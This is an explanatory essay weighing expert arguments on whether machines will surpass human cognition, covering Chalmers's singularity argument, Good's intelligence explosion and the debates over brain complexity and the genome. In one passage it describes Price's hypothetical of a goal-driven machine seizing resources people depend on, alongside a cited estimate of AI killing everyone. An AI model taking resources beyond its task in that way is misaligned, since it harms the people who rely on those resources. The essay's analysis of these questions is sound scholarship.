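# Will machine cognition overtake human cognition within decades? The expert positions and the evidence

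## The two positions and what each one claims

Machine cognition is a computer system's capacity to perceive, learn, remember, reason, plan and use language. Philosophers, computer scientists and the heads of technology companies disagree about whether it will overtake human cognition within a few decades. Some expect machines to surpass people soon in many domains. Others hold that we understand our own thinking too poorly to build a machine that thinks.

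Two short articles from the early 2010s set out the disagreement. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, the philosopher Huw Price (2013) saw strong reasons to think that humans are nearing "the point at which intelligence escapes the constraints of biology". A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy a mobile animal can find, and it had to be reachable by mutation and selection from what existed some tens of millions of years ago. Engineers work under different limits, so their machines may come to do the kinds of things a brain does, much faster and better. Price gave no date, writing only that he saw no good reason to believe that this will never happen or that it is too far off for us to care about.

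Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves had taken the other side in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines would surpass all human capabilities around 2045, an event that he and others call the singularity. Allen and Greaves objected that faster computers would not be enough, because someone also has to create smarter software. They wrote that this "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (quoted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011), and they thought science had barely begun to develop that understanding. They expected progress to be slow because of what they called the complexity brake, meaning that the more we learn about the brain, the harder it becomes to learn more. They still thought a singularity "might one day occur".

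The two articles contradict each other less than their tone suggests. If a machine passed the human level in 2080, most of what both articles claim could still be true. Price even grants that working out how biology produced intelligence might be beyond us for the foreseeable future. He differs from Allen and Greaves mainly in how much weight he gives that possibility.

### The terms

Machines overtake human cognition when they do better than skilled humans at a stated task or domain, whether or not they use the same methods. Pocket calculators, for example, overtook people decades ago, but only at arithmetic.

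Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is commonly defined as a machine that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but the details vary, as do answers to whether AGI exists yet. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) quote that line as one of several definitions that suit the people who offer them, and conclude that the term has no precise meaning. A much-cited 2007 definition of intelligence, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is based on an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments rather than on economic work. A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains.

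A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further by reward or human feedback. A recent example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems with each other or with people. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions in words, so the system has to infer the goal as well as reach it.

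A neural network takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes them through a simple fixed function, and repeats this over many layers to produce its output. The weights start at random, so the first outputs are useless. A training program then feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one, and expresses the gap as a single number, the loss. Calculus gives the direction in which each weight must move to lower the loss, and the program moves every weight a little that way, replacing *w* with *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and *η* is a small step size. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text, and the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 after "The capital of France is", the loss is 1.61. Once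 training has raised that probability to 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The program repeats these weight adjustments over an enormous amount of text. The designers choose the network's layout, the data and the loss. Unlike the programmers of ordinary software, they do not write the rules by which the finished network answers, and they cannot simply read those rules off the weights afterwards.

### Three questions that people run together

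The debate involves three questions: whether machines can overtake human cognition at all, whether we must understand our own cognition first, and when it might happen. The last two arise only for people who think it is possible, and their answer to one doesn't determine their answer to the other. In much of the public argument, people are answering different questions.

Kurzweil and Allen both allow that machines may overtake human cognition, but they disagree about whether this will happen by 2045. Their views on the need to understand the brain are closer than one might expect. In his reply to Allen, Kurzweil denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding how it processes information. He thought researchers need to know in detail how each type of neuron works and how the brain's functional modules connect, and that they could then borrow the brain's methods. But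 he also remarked that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. That remark is the reply's strongest challenge to Allen's premise that this understanding is necessary. If Kurzweil is right, understanding the brain would speed up the work but would not be required for it.

The writer Lincoln Cannon went further within days of Allen's article. His *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) argued that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand, so they could build a superior machine before they have a theory of the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, shows that Allen and Greaves had partly anticipated this argument. It lists copying a brain and building an equivalent from scratch as separate routes, and reports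 their view that neither would succeed by 2045. On that reading, their case depends on the pace of several kinds of research, including AI research.

Yann LeCun, whose work helped to found modern neural-network research, doesn't fit neatly into either camp. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he said in a Paris lecture in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to systems with human-like intelligence. His alternative is a "world model", a system that builds an internal representation of its surroundings and uses it to predict what will happen next, whereas a language model mostly learns to continue a sequence of words. His disagreement is about method, but it has implications for timing because a field on the wrong path will take longer. Alliancy's report gives no date, and nothing in it suggests that he thinks the goal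 is out of reach.

Ben Goertzel has promoted the idea of AGI since it was unfashionable. He told George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "the human level is an arbitrary point", so he has no doubt that machines can pass it. He has also been using Astra, and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and still lacks a creative spark. He could therefore be counted for or against the claim that machines will overtake us, depending on the question he was asked.

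### Performance and mechanism

A machine matches human performance if its results are as good as a person's, but it matches human mechanism only if it reaches them in the same way. Language is a good example of how far the two can differ. Musser reports that people with brain damage can lose the ability to understand or speak words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language in humans is a separate faculty. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says that language models have no clean division between language and reasoning. He says that predicting the next word well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, and that a system that has both can take on an open-ended range of tasks. A language model could therefore get the same exam marks as a mathematician while being organised quite differently.

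Overtaking, as defined above, concerns only performance. How a system gets its answers still matters as evidence, because it affects how far we can generalize from a result. When a pupil multiplies three-digit numbers correctly by the school method, we expect her to manage five digits, since we know what she is doing. We have less reason to expect that of a system that multiplies three-digit numbers correctly by some unknown means.

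Much of the disagreement over the word "intelligence" comes from this distinction, because some people use the word for what a system achieves and others for what goes on inside it. A commentary in *Nature* in early 2026 used it in the first sense, counting language models as generally intelligent because they perform well, and with some depth, across mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, accepts that the models do these things but rejects the word because it invites readers to infer a human-like process behind results that the machine reached by other means. He blames functionalism, which he describes as assuming that whatever consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Philosophers would usually call that behaviourism, since functionalists also care how a system's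 inner states cause one another. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell likewise denies that AI thinks or reasons as humans do, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), and wants better ways to measure machine cognition.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, also answers the *Nature* commentary, and it mixes two objections. One is about mechanism, that language models only approximate intelligence statistically. The other is that success on well-known tasks does not show robust competence on new ones. This second objection is about performance, so anyone can test it by setting new tasks. It is the stronger objection to claims about machines overtaking humans, and it does not depend on how intelligence is defined.

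Musser gives another reason for the confusion, which is that a system's generality is independent of its ability. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas judges by generality and argues that AGI arrived with those early models. Many others now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or are asking whether a machine is conscious. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, adds that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet and should learn better than we do from less.

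Company leaders have used the term "AGI" even more loosely. Earlier in 2026, R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way to saying that AGI exists, and that he expected it to handle almost any intellectual task one does on a computer. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had just declared AGI achieved, on the ground that an AI agent might make a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In September, speaking about Astra, Huang said that AGI had arrived and Brockman said that, for him personally, "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test, so evidence can neither confirm nor refute their claims.

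### What a machine does, and why it matters

In 2013, Price responded to people who reject talk of machines more intelligent than us because nobody can say what intelligence is. His advice was to "think about what it does". Humans differ from other species, roughly, in being much better at controlling our environment, so he suggested asking whether machines might one day control it better still. Quibbling over the word "control" doesn't avoid the question, because machines already control things in a plain sense when they drive cars. Price gave the same reply to people who take comfort in a deep difference between minds and computers. Even if no computer ever writes philosophy or appreciates the sublime, that is no reason to think one could not manage the physical world more effectively than we do.

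The reply works well against attempts to settle the question by definition, but it does not show that machines will overtake humans. Control is also an awkward measure of cognition, because it depends on access as well as ability. For example, a mediocre system connected to a power grid's controls has more control than a brilliant one that can only answer questions.

For catastrophic risk, though, control is the right thing to look at. Price's example is a machine with a simple goal, such as producing furniture, that finds it can increase its output greatly by taking over resources people depend on. Being unable to do philosophy would not make such a machine any safer. How worried one should be therefore depends partly on how capable one expects machines to become. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that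 smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. LeCun dismisses such scenarios, in part because he thinks language models are too limited to threaten humanity.

### The positions side by side

These positions rest on different kinds of evidence. A new benchmark record is relevant to what Quattrociocchi and his co-authors say but barely relevant to the argument from biological constraints. A discovery in neuroscience would not affect LeCun's case against language models.

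| Claim | Holder | Kind of evidence relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are likely to pass the human level at some point, with no date given | Price | Argument from principle: limits on the brain do not bind machines |
| Machines will outrun all human capabilities around 2045 | Kurzweil, in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* | Past trends in the price and capacity of computing |
| It might happen one day, but not by 2045, because we understand cognition too poorly | Allen and Greaves | The pace and history of brain science |
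| It does not require us to understand the brain | Cannon | Scanning and simulation of systems that nobody fully understands |
| Language models have been general for years | Agüera y Arcas, in Musser | The range of tasks that models do without direct training |
| Language models will not lead to human-like intelligence | LeCun, in Alliancy | What a system can and cannot learn from predicting words |
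| High benchmark scores do not amount to general intelligence | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Failures outside tests, and the older definitions of AGI |
| "AGI" names no particular technology | Hanna and Bender | Comparison of rival definitions and the interests behind them |

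## Arguments from principle that machines can pass the human level

An argument from principle relies on general facts about brains, evolution and engineering rather than on the performance of existing machines. Price gives one with three premises. The first is that human intelligence owes its level and shape to accidents of biology, such as limits on the brain's size and energy supply. The second is that this intelligence has hardly changed for many thousands of years, and that it accounts for our success as a species and much of our sense of who we are. The third is that technology will probably let us get around the biological limits, either by altering our own minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

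The second premise explains why the outcome would matter but gives no reason to expect it. The first premise is hard to dispute. If the human level is an accident of anatomy and diet, we have no reason to expect machines to stop at that level. But they might stop below it, because machines have their own limits on data, electricity and money, and the first premise doesn't show that these limits are higher than ours. Price relies on two challenges to doubters to support that claim.

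Price calls the first "the blow to the head". Most of the mechanisms that biology uses to make us intelligent are in the brain, where people can inspect them. Anyone who understood the brain would know, at least in principle, how to get the same result artificially. Price admits that biology may have reached some fundamental maximum, or that working out its methods may be beyond us, but he asks whether doubters would bet their grandchildren's lives on either possibility. Those stakes are a good reason to prepare for machines that surpass us even if the odds are low, but they don't raise the odds.

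In the second challenge, "the blow from below", Price starts at the low end and asks how far up machines could get, such as to the level of a fish or an early mammal. Wherever the doubter stops, Price asks what biology does next that no non-biological machine could possibly do, and he says he has no idea what the answer could be. Someone who thinks human-level machines are impossible needs to answer him, but someone who thinks only that each step up is harder than the last doesn't, because they aren't claiming that machines must stop at some level.

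### Chalmers's numbered version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the case out in steps, so that a critic can see exactly which one to deny. He uses "AI" in a narrow sense, for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

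1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after that.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every step also assumes that no "defeater" intervenes, meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war could be a defeater, and so could a collective decision not to build intelligent machines. The argument isn't empty, because the proviso doesn't cover every possible cause of failure. If engineers try to build such machines for centuries and cannot, the first premise is false.

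Chalmers measures intelligence by what a system does, not by how it works. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a system could copy our behaviour and still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he points out that his argument does not depend on settling this dispute, because machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

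### Copying a brain

His first support for premise 1 is whole-brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour. He argues that the brain, like every other organ, is a machine in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that we will eventually be able to emulate it. The emulation would behave roughly as a person does, and so would count as AI.

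The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose object to this argument on the grounds that human thought goes beyond anything an algorithm can do. Hubert Dreyfus objects that the brain does not work by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replies that none of this would stop us from building an artificial brain. Penrose, for instance, thinks that the brain exploits non-algorithmic quantum processes, but if a brain can exploit them, an artificial device might too. If Penrose were right, however, no computer of the present kind could reach the human level, and engineers would have to start again with different hardware.

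Another objection is that the mind is partly non-physical and acts on the brain from outside. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, but he considers the question open because we know so little about the brain and consciousness.

### The argument from evolution

The second argument for premise 1 is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Chalmers tightens the argument by specifying that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who still rejects the argument has to say that evolution had help, extraordinary luck, or a history too complicated to imitate.

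Evolution may have produced intelligence by luck, which is a serious difficulty for the argument that engineers can produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however hard it is for such life to evolve. Whether it evolves on one Earth-like planet in ten or one in a trillion, everybody who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it happened. We therefore cannot use our own existence to choose between the two possibilities. If the rate is one in a trillion, evolution's success was a fluke and does not show that intelligence is easy to produce.

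Rescuing the argument requires evidence that our existence does not guarantee. Shulman and Bostrom look for it in the timing of events in the evolutionary record and in convergent evolution, where separate lineages arrive at the same ability. Octopuses, for example, became clever independently of us, since our last common ancestor with them was probably something like a flatworm. Our existence required intelligent ancestors but not clever octopuses, so their cleverness suggests that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly capable one without extraordinary luck. The intelligence of crows supports the same conclusion.

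Two gaps remain in the argument. Only one surviving lineage advanced from the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee to ours, so that last step may have been the improbable one. The flatworm-like ancestor may also, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Even if such ancestors are rare, observers should expect to descend from one.

The selection effect weakens evolution only as evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Even one lucky success shows that it is possible. The selection effect does not affect the emulation argument, since someone who copies a finished brain does not have to repeat the search that produced it.

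The amount of computation required is a separate problem. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum website, reports Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that matching the computation in the entire evolution of intelligence would take more than a century of Moore's law. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so a century of it means 50 doublings, or a factor of about 10¹⁵. Nobody will rerun evolution by brute force soon, but engineers do not have to, because neural-network training calculates which changes will help, whereas evolution keeps whichever random variants happen to do better. The argument from evolution does not establish how much computation this saves, which is an empirical question.

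### Why no date follows

In both of these arguments, the words "before long" come from a premise. The fact that the brain is a machine does not establish when we will be able to emulate it, nor does the fact that evolution made intelligence establish when we will. People could see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

Chalmers chose "within centuries" because it was conservative compared with the decades that many advocates had predicted. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it before about 2040. He expected software to be a bigger obstacle than hardware, and wrote that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He also conceded that AI research had a long record of failed optimistic predictions, and that because many had not been obviously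 unreasonable at the time, their failure should make us revise our expectations. So one can accept his whole argument and still agree with Allen and Greaves that 2045 is too early.

Defenders can answer that their arguments at least show forecasters what to measure, such as progress in brain scanning or the amount of computation a brain performs. That is fair, but forecasters then base their dates on the measurements rather than the arguments, and different people can interpret the measurements differently.

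### Beyond the human level

Premise 2 is that a machine at the human level would soon lead to one above it. Chalmers's reason is that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Likewise, a more accurate emulation of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain, although it might run faster or help researchers find a better method. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Developers make today's language models by machine learning, so the premise fits how the field has developed.

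Someone who rejects the argument that machines can pass the human level could say that humans happen to be at or near a ceiling on intelligence, or that we can create intelligence up to exactly our own level but no higher. Both claims are logically possible, but either would be a remarkable coincidence, given how many of the limits on our brains have to do with anatomy and food.

Premise 3, the step from AI+ to AI++, comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine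 is the last invention people need ever make.

Good welcomed the prospect and opened the article by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, which is at least part of the premise that Allen and Greaves later used against the singularity.

Chalmers separates this from another argument, about speed. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of work by their designers, who are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years, by which time speed has become infinite. Chalmers notes that physics rules out infinite speed. A more practical problem is that speeding up the designers' thinking does not speed up the construction of chip factories.

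### Diminishing returns

Good's argument requires more than each machine being able to improve on the last. Chalmers identifies the crucial assumption as that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis.

Even if every machine designs a better one than itself, as Good said, the outcome depends heavily on the thesis. Suppose the first machine above the human level is 10% more intelligent than its designers, on some scale where percentages make sense. If every later generation also gains 10%, the 49th machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as those designers. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Intelligence then levels off about 21% above the human level, because the product of 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on never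 reaches 1.22. Gains might also shrink more slowly, say to 10% divided by the number of the generation. Intelligence then has no upper limit, but a hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the argument, and offers two replies. His first reply is that small differences in ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. On a scale that runs down to a mouse, Turing was not very far from the average person, yet he designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, though we chose it with hindsight, and Turing had the mathematics of his time to build on. His second reply is that a modest gain in intelligence with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion. That seems right,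 but it is a weaker claim than premise 3.

Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, expects the returns on intelligence to diminish sharply at some point, but asks whether that point is anywhere near the human level. Besides the birth canal and the energy supply, he lists limits on how fast neurons can signal and how reliably their ion channels work, and notes that wiring takes up a growing share of the volume of larger brains. He sees no obvious reason why returns should fall off at the same level where these biological limits hold humans. He allows, however, that returns may have been diminishing all along, but slowly enough that evolution still favored more intelligence.

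Sotala also considers whether the benefits of extra ability shrink among the most able people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project, has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able people over decades. Within the top 1% of ability, 32% of those in the highest quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20% of those in the lowest, and 3% compared with 0.4% won tenure at one of the top 50 US universities. So extra ability still helps at the top of the human range. But tenured posts go to whoever is ahead of the other candidates, and a small lead can be enough. The figures don't measure how much more the most able people can work out, which is what the proportionality thesis is about.

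Intelligence may also not be a single thing, but Chalmers's argument doesn't require it to be. It requires only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers might build systems that program better still. Other abilities would then improve to the extent that they correlate with programming. Chalmers calls the strength of those links an open question. He says they could be indirect, since a superb programmer that was poor at biology might still be able to build a system that was good at it. He thinks that if anything stops an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be that people or the machines themselves choose not to continue.

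### How much room there is above human experts

Sotala tries to describe what thinking above the human level would involve, which the arguments so far leave open, by asking what human experts do and where they fall short. He takes intelligence to be the ability to learn, from few observations, which actions will best further one's goals. In his reading, research on expertise suggests that skilled people do this by recognising patterns and by running simulations in their heads.

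In one of his examples, a fire lieutenant led a crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire. Water had little effect, and the room was too hot and strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and moments later the floor collapsed into a basement fire he hadn't known about. He at first attributed his decision to extra-sensory perception, but he had unconsciously compared the scene with his stored expectations of kitchen fires. A machine could form such expectations from far more cases than anyone meets in a career. It could also find regularities that people would never think to look for. The program AlphaGo did this in 2016, when it made moves at the board game Go that professionals watching called creative.

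Simulation may leave machines even more room to outperform people. People's mental simulations tend to involve about three causal factors and six changes of state, perhaps because working memory holds no more. Computer models handle thousands of variables. Sotala thinks even a few extra variables could improve predictions a lot. He cites a professor who used only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less skilled experts named two of these three variables but did not simulate their effects.

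Sotala draws a similar lesson from "superforecasters", the best performers in a large forecasting contest. They predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other contestants predicted events 100 days away, probably without considering vastly more factors. But the same evidence could mean that extra factors add little, if an expert can reach most of the achievable accuracy with three. Sotala also warns that adding memory chips isn't enough to give a computer more working memory in the relevant sense, since human working memory seems to depend partly on telling relevant information from irrelevant.

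The world also limits how well anyone can predict it. In many systems, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors in a weather model doubled every day, forecasting ten days further ahead would require measurements about 1,000 times as precise, however clever the forecaster. Experience barely helps in fields that offer almost no reliable cues. Sotala's examples are long-range political forecasts and the future prices of individual shares. Critics of the intelligence explosion infer from such limits that a superhuman machine might have only a modest advantage over us.

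Sotala accepts these limits but rejects the inference drawn from them, because nothing shows that people are already close to the limits. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory, so a field that looks unpredictable to one forecaster may be predictable to a better one. A machine also doesn't need to foresee everything. A strong chess player can't calculate the whole game from the first move, but wins by responding better to each position.

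The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objects that knowledge comes from interacting with the world, which faster thinking cannot speed up. Sotala answers that existing records can often replace that interaction. Chess players learn more from predicting the moves in old grandmaster games than from playing, and the internet holds an enormous record of how people behave. Mathematics and software security need little interaction with the outside world, though physics would probably still need new experiments. If Sotala is right, machines should pass people earliest where feedback is quick and clear, and gain least in fields such as long-range politics, where human experts have little skill to surpass.

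## The argument that we must first understand our own cognition

Someone can accept that machines could in principle pass the human level and still expect a very long wait, on the ground that nobody knows what to build. That was Allen and Greaves's position in 2011. AI Impacts lays out their case as a series of steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as enough hardware.
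2. That software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a copy of a brain, or from engineers who build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Brain science has barely begun to explain cognition, and it is not accelerating enough to finish the job by 2045.
4. Copying a brain takes knowledge of how its parts behave as well as a good scan, and that knowledge is not growing exponentially.
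5. AI research is far from building an equivalent from scratch, and it is not improving fast.
6. So human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

To support step 4, Allen and Greaves argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the diagram doesn't show how the parts work together.

Step 2 allows for engineers who know little about the brain, so this version of the argument is weaker than some of Allen and Greaves's own sentences. *Existential risk from AI*, a page of extracts from their article, quotes them as writing that without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition" we cannot create the software at all. If that were strictly true, step 5 would be unnecessary, because building from scratch would be impossible rather than slow. But evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, which is a counterexample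 to the strict claim, though not to the weaker claim that every available route is slow.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves expected brain science to stay slow partly because its discoveries come irregularly. Their examples include long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connection between neurons after repeated activity, and neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself. Irregular progress makes Kurzweil's date unreliable, but it does not necessarily mean the event will come later, because an unexpected breakthrough might bring it forward.

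Their specific reason to expect delay is the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation in its neural structure. They thought this was typical of natural systems, where deeper study requires more specialised knowledge and increasingly complicated extensions to theories.

Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) had already made a similar argument that can be put into numbers. If each 1% improvement in a technology is ten times as hard as the one before, a thousandfold improvement in research tools yields only three more percentage points. If the tools double in power every two years, each point takes about 6.6 years, and ten points take 66. Exponential progress in the tools then produces only slow, steady progress on the problem. Skepticblog contrasts this with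 the sequencing of the human genome, where the last tenth was about as hard as the first, so better machines led directly to faster results.

The factor of ten is only an illustration. If each point were twice as hard as the last, ten points would take 20 years. Nobody has measured the true factor for brain science, and there is no agreed definition of a point. AI Impacts makes a similar criticism of Allen and Greaves, that their claims about the pace of research are qualitative, so it is hard to tell whether slow progress will reach a distant goal by a given date.

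The argument also depends on how much of the brain's complexity matters. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. If the differences among neurons are similarly unimportant, we could understand cognition while most of the detail remained unknown, but not if those differences carry the information that makes thought possible.

### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil bases his prediction on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that the capacity and price-performance of information technology improve exponentially. Allen and Greaves objected that this is not a physical law and that such trends hold only until they stop. Kurzweil replied in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* that the laws of thermodynamics also emerge from unpredictable events, since each particle in a gas moves at random but the gas as a whole behaves predictably. He thinks the same is true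 of technology projects. He argues that when one technique nears its limit, researchers look harder for the next, as they did when vacuum tubes could shrink no further.

The comparison with a gas is loose. A gas contains an enormous number of particles that move almost independently, while technology projects are far fewer and often depend on the same funding, suppliers and ideas. The vacuum tubes are a better example, but they are hardware, and Allen and Greaves were complaining about software.

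Kurzweil's argument from the genome bears more directly on that complaint. Allen had said that every structure and neural circuit in the brain is unique. Kurzweil answered that such a design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, while the genome, which holds the brain's design, is only tens of millions of bytes. He concluded that the brain must get its 100 trillion or so connections largely by repetition. He counts about a billion pattern-recognising modules in the cortex and says that even the connections between them are massively redundant.

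Kurzweil starts from a figure of 800 million bytes for the human genome, which is close to the actual size. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it takes two bits to record. The total is 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 million bytes. His figure for the compressed size varies. Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* gives 23 million bytes, *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* gives 30 to 100 million, and elsewhere he gives about 50 million.

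He says he gets to 50 million bytes by lossless compression, which loses no letters. But the best DNA compression programs need roughly 1.6 bits per letter, which leaves more than 600 million bytes. Science 2.0 complained that he treats sequences as unimportant because they appear in many places. Lossless compression would not do that, but a figure as low as 50 million suggests that he left something out. A different calculation does give a number of that size. Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves about 8.2% of the human genome, or about 64 million of its 775 million bytes.

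The dispute hardly affects his conclusion. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so naming the neuron at the far end of one connection takes about 36 bits, and a list of 100 trillion connections would fill about 450 trillion bytes. That is nearly 600,000 times the size of the whole uncompressed genome. Kurzweil is right that the genome cannot list the connections one by one, and that they must come from general rules together with whatever the growing brain takes from its surroundings. (His further claim that the design is "about a billion times simpler" than the finished brain looks too high. At 50 million bytes for the design, it would require some 500 bytes for every connection.)

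Biologists had attacked the argument in 2010, when Kurzweil used it in an earlier dispute. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, objected that the information in a seed puts no upper limit on the complexity of the process it starts, if later steps add more information. Nobody would count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that operating systems and computer games contain very little information. Someone who wrote a perfect emulator of the processor would still not have the game Halo.

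Part of this objection has an exact version in the theory of computation. The length of the shortest program that produces an object *x*, written *K*(*x*), depends on the machine that runs it. For two machines A and B, *K*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) ≤ *K*<sub>B</sub>(*x*) + *c*, where *c* is the length of a program that makes A behave like B. The genome is a short program for a cell inside a body. To use it on a computer, a programmer would also have to write a program that describes how cells and bodies behave, and nobody knows how long that program would be.

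Skepticblog adds that a brain develops by interacting with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language. The repeated modules also differ, because each has its own pattern of connections to other regions and to the body. These patterns are fairly simple and regular in the primary visual cortex, which is why researchers have made the most progress there. We cannot yet say how a pattern of connections in the regions behind abstract thought represents a word.

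Even if Kurzweil's numbers are exactly right, a small design can be very hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key fits into 16 bytes, but no existing computer could find it by trying every possibility. The genome argument limits the size of the design but gives little evidence about how long it will take to find, which is what the complexity brake is about.

Kurzweil grants that experience and learning add a great deal of information to the brain, but he points out that AI systems can learn too. This point has held up better than his arithmetic. Myers assumed that researchers would have to work out the brain's software because it wasn't available ready-made, but a machine that learned from experience could acquire software that nobody had worked out.

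### Skill, relevance and creativity

Other writers were more specific about what we fail to understand. For Hubert Dreyfus, who had attacked AI since the 1960s, it was skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules and experts mostly do not. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced one responds to the whole situation and can't say how. The brothers asked Julio Kaplan, an international master at chess, to play at about five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the sums left him almost no attention for working out moves.

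One demonstration with one player is weak evidence, and it leaves open whether Kaplan's brain was following rules he was unaware of. But it supports a practical objection to the "expert systems" of the time, which engineers built by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules. If experts cannot report how they do what they do, the interviews will miss most of the skill.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that anything a person knows may bear on anything else, so a fact from botany could in principle count for or against a theory in astronomy. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he added that a belief's importance depends on its context. The belief that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates your plans if you meant to sail to Chicago but not if you meant to drive. A program that inspects beliefs one at a time will miss this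 dependence, and a program that checks every combination will never finish, since even 1,000 beliefs have about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations. Fodor thought nobody knew how people bring the few relevant beliefs to mind.

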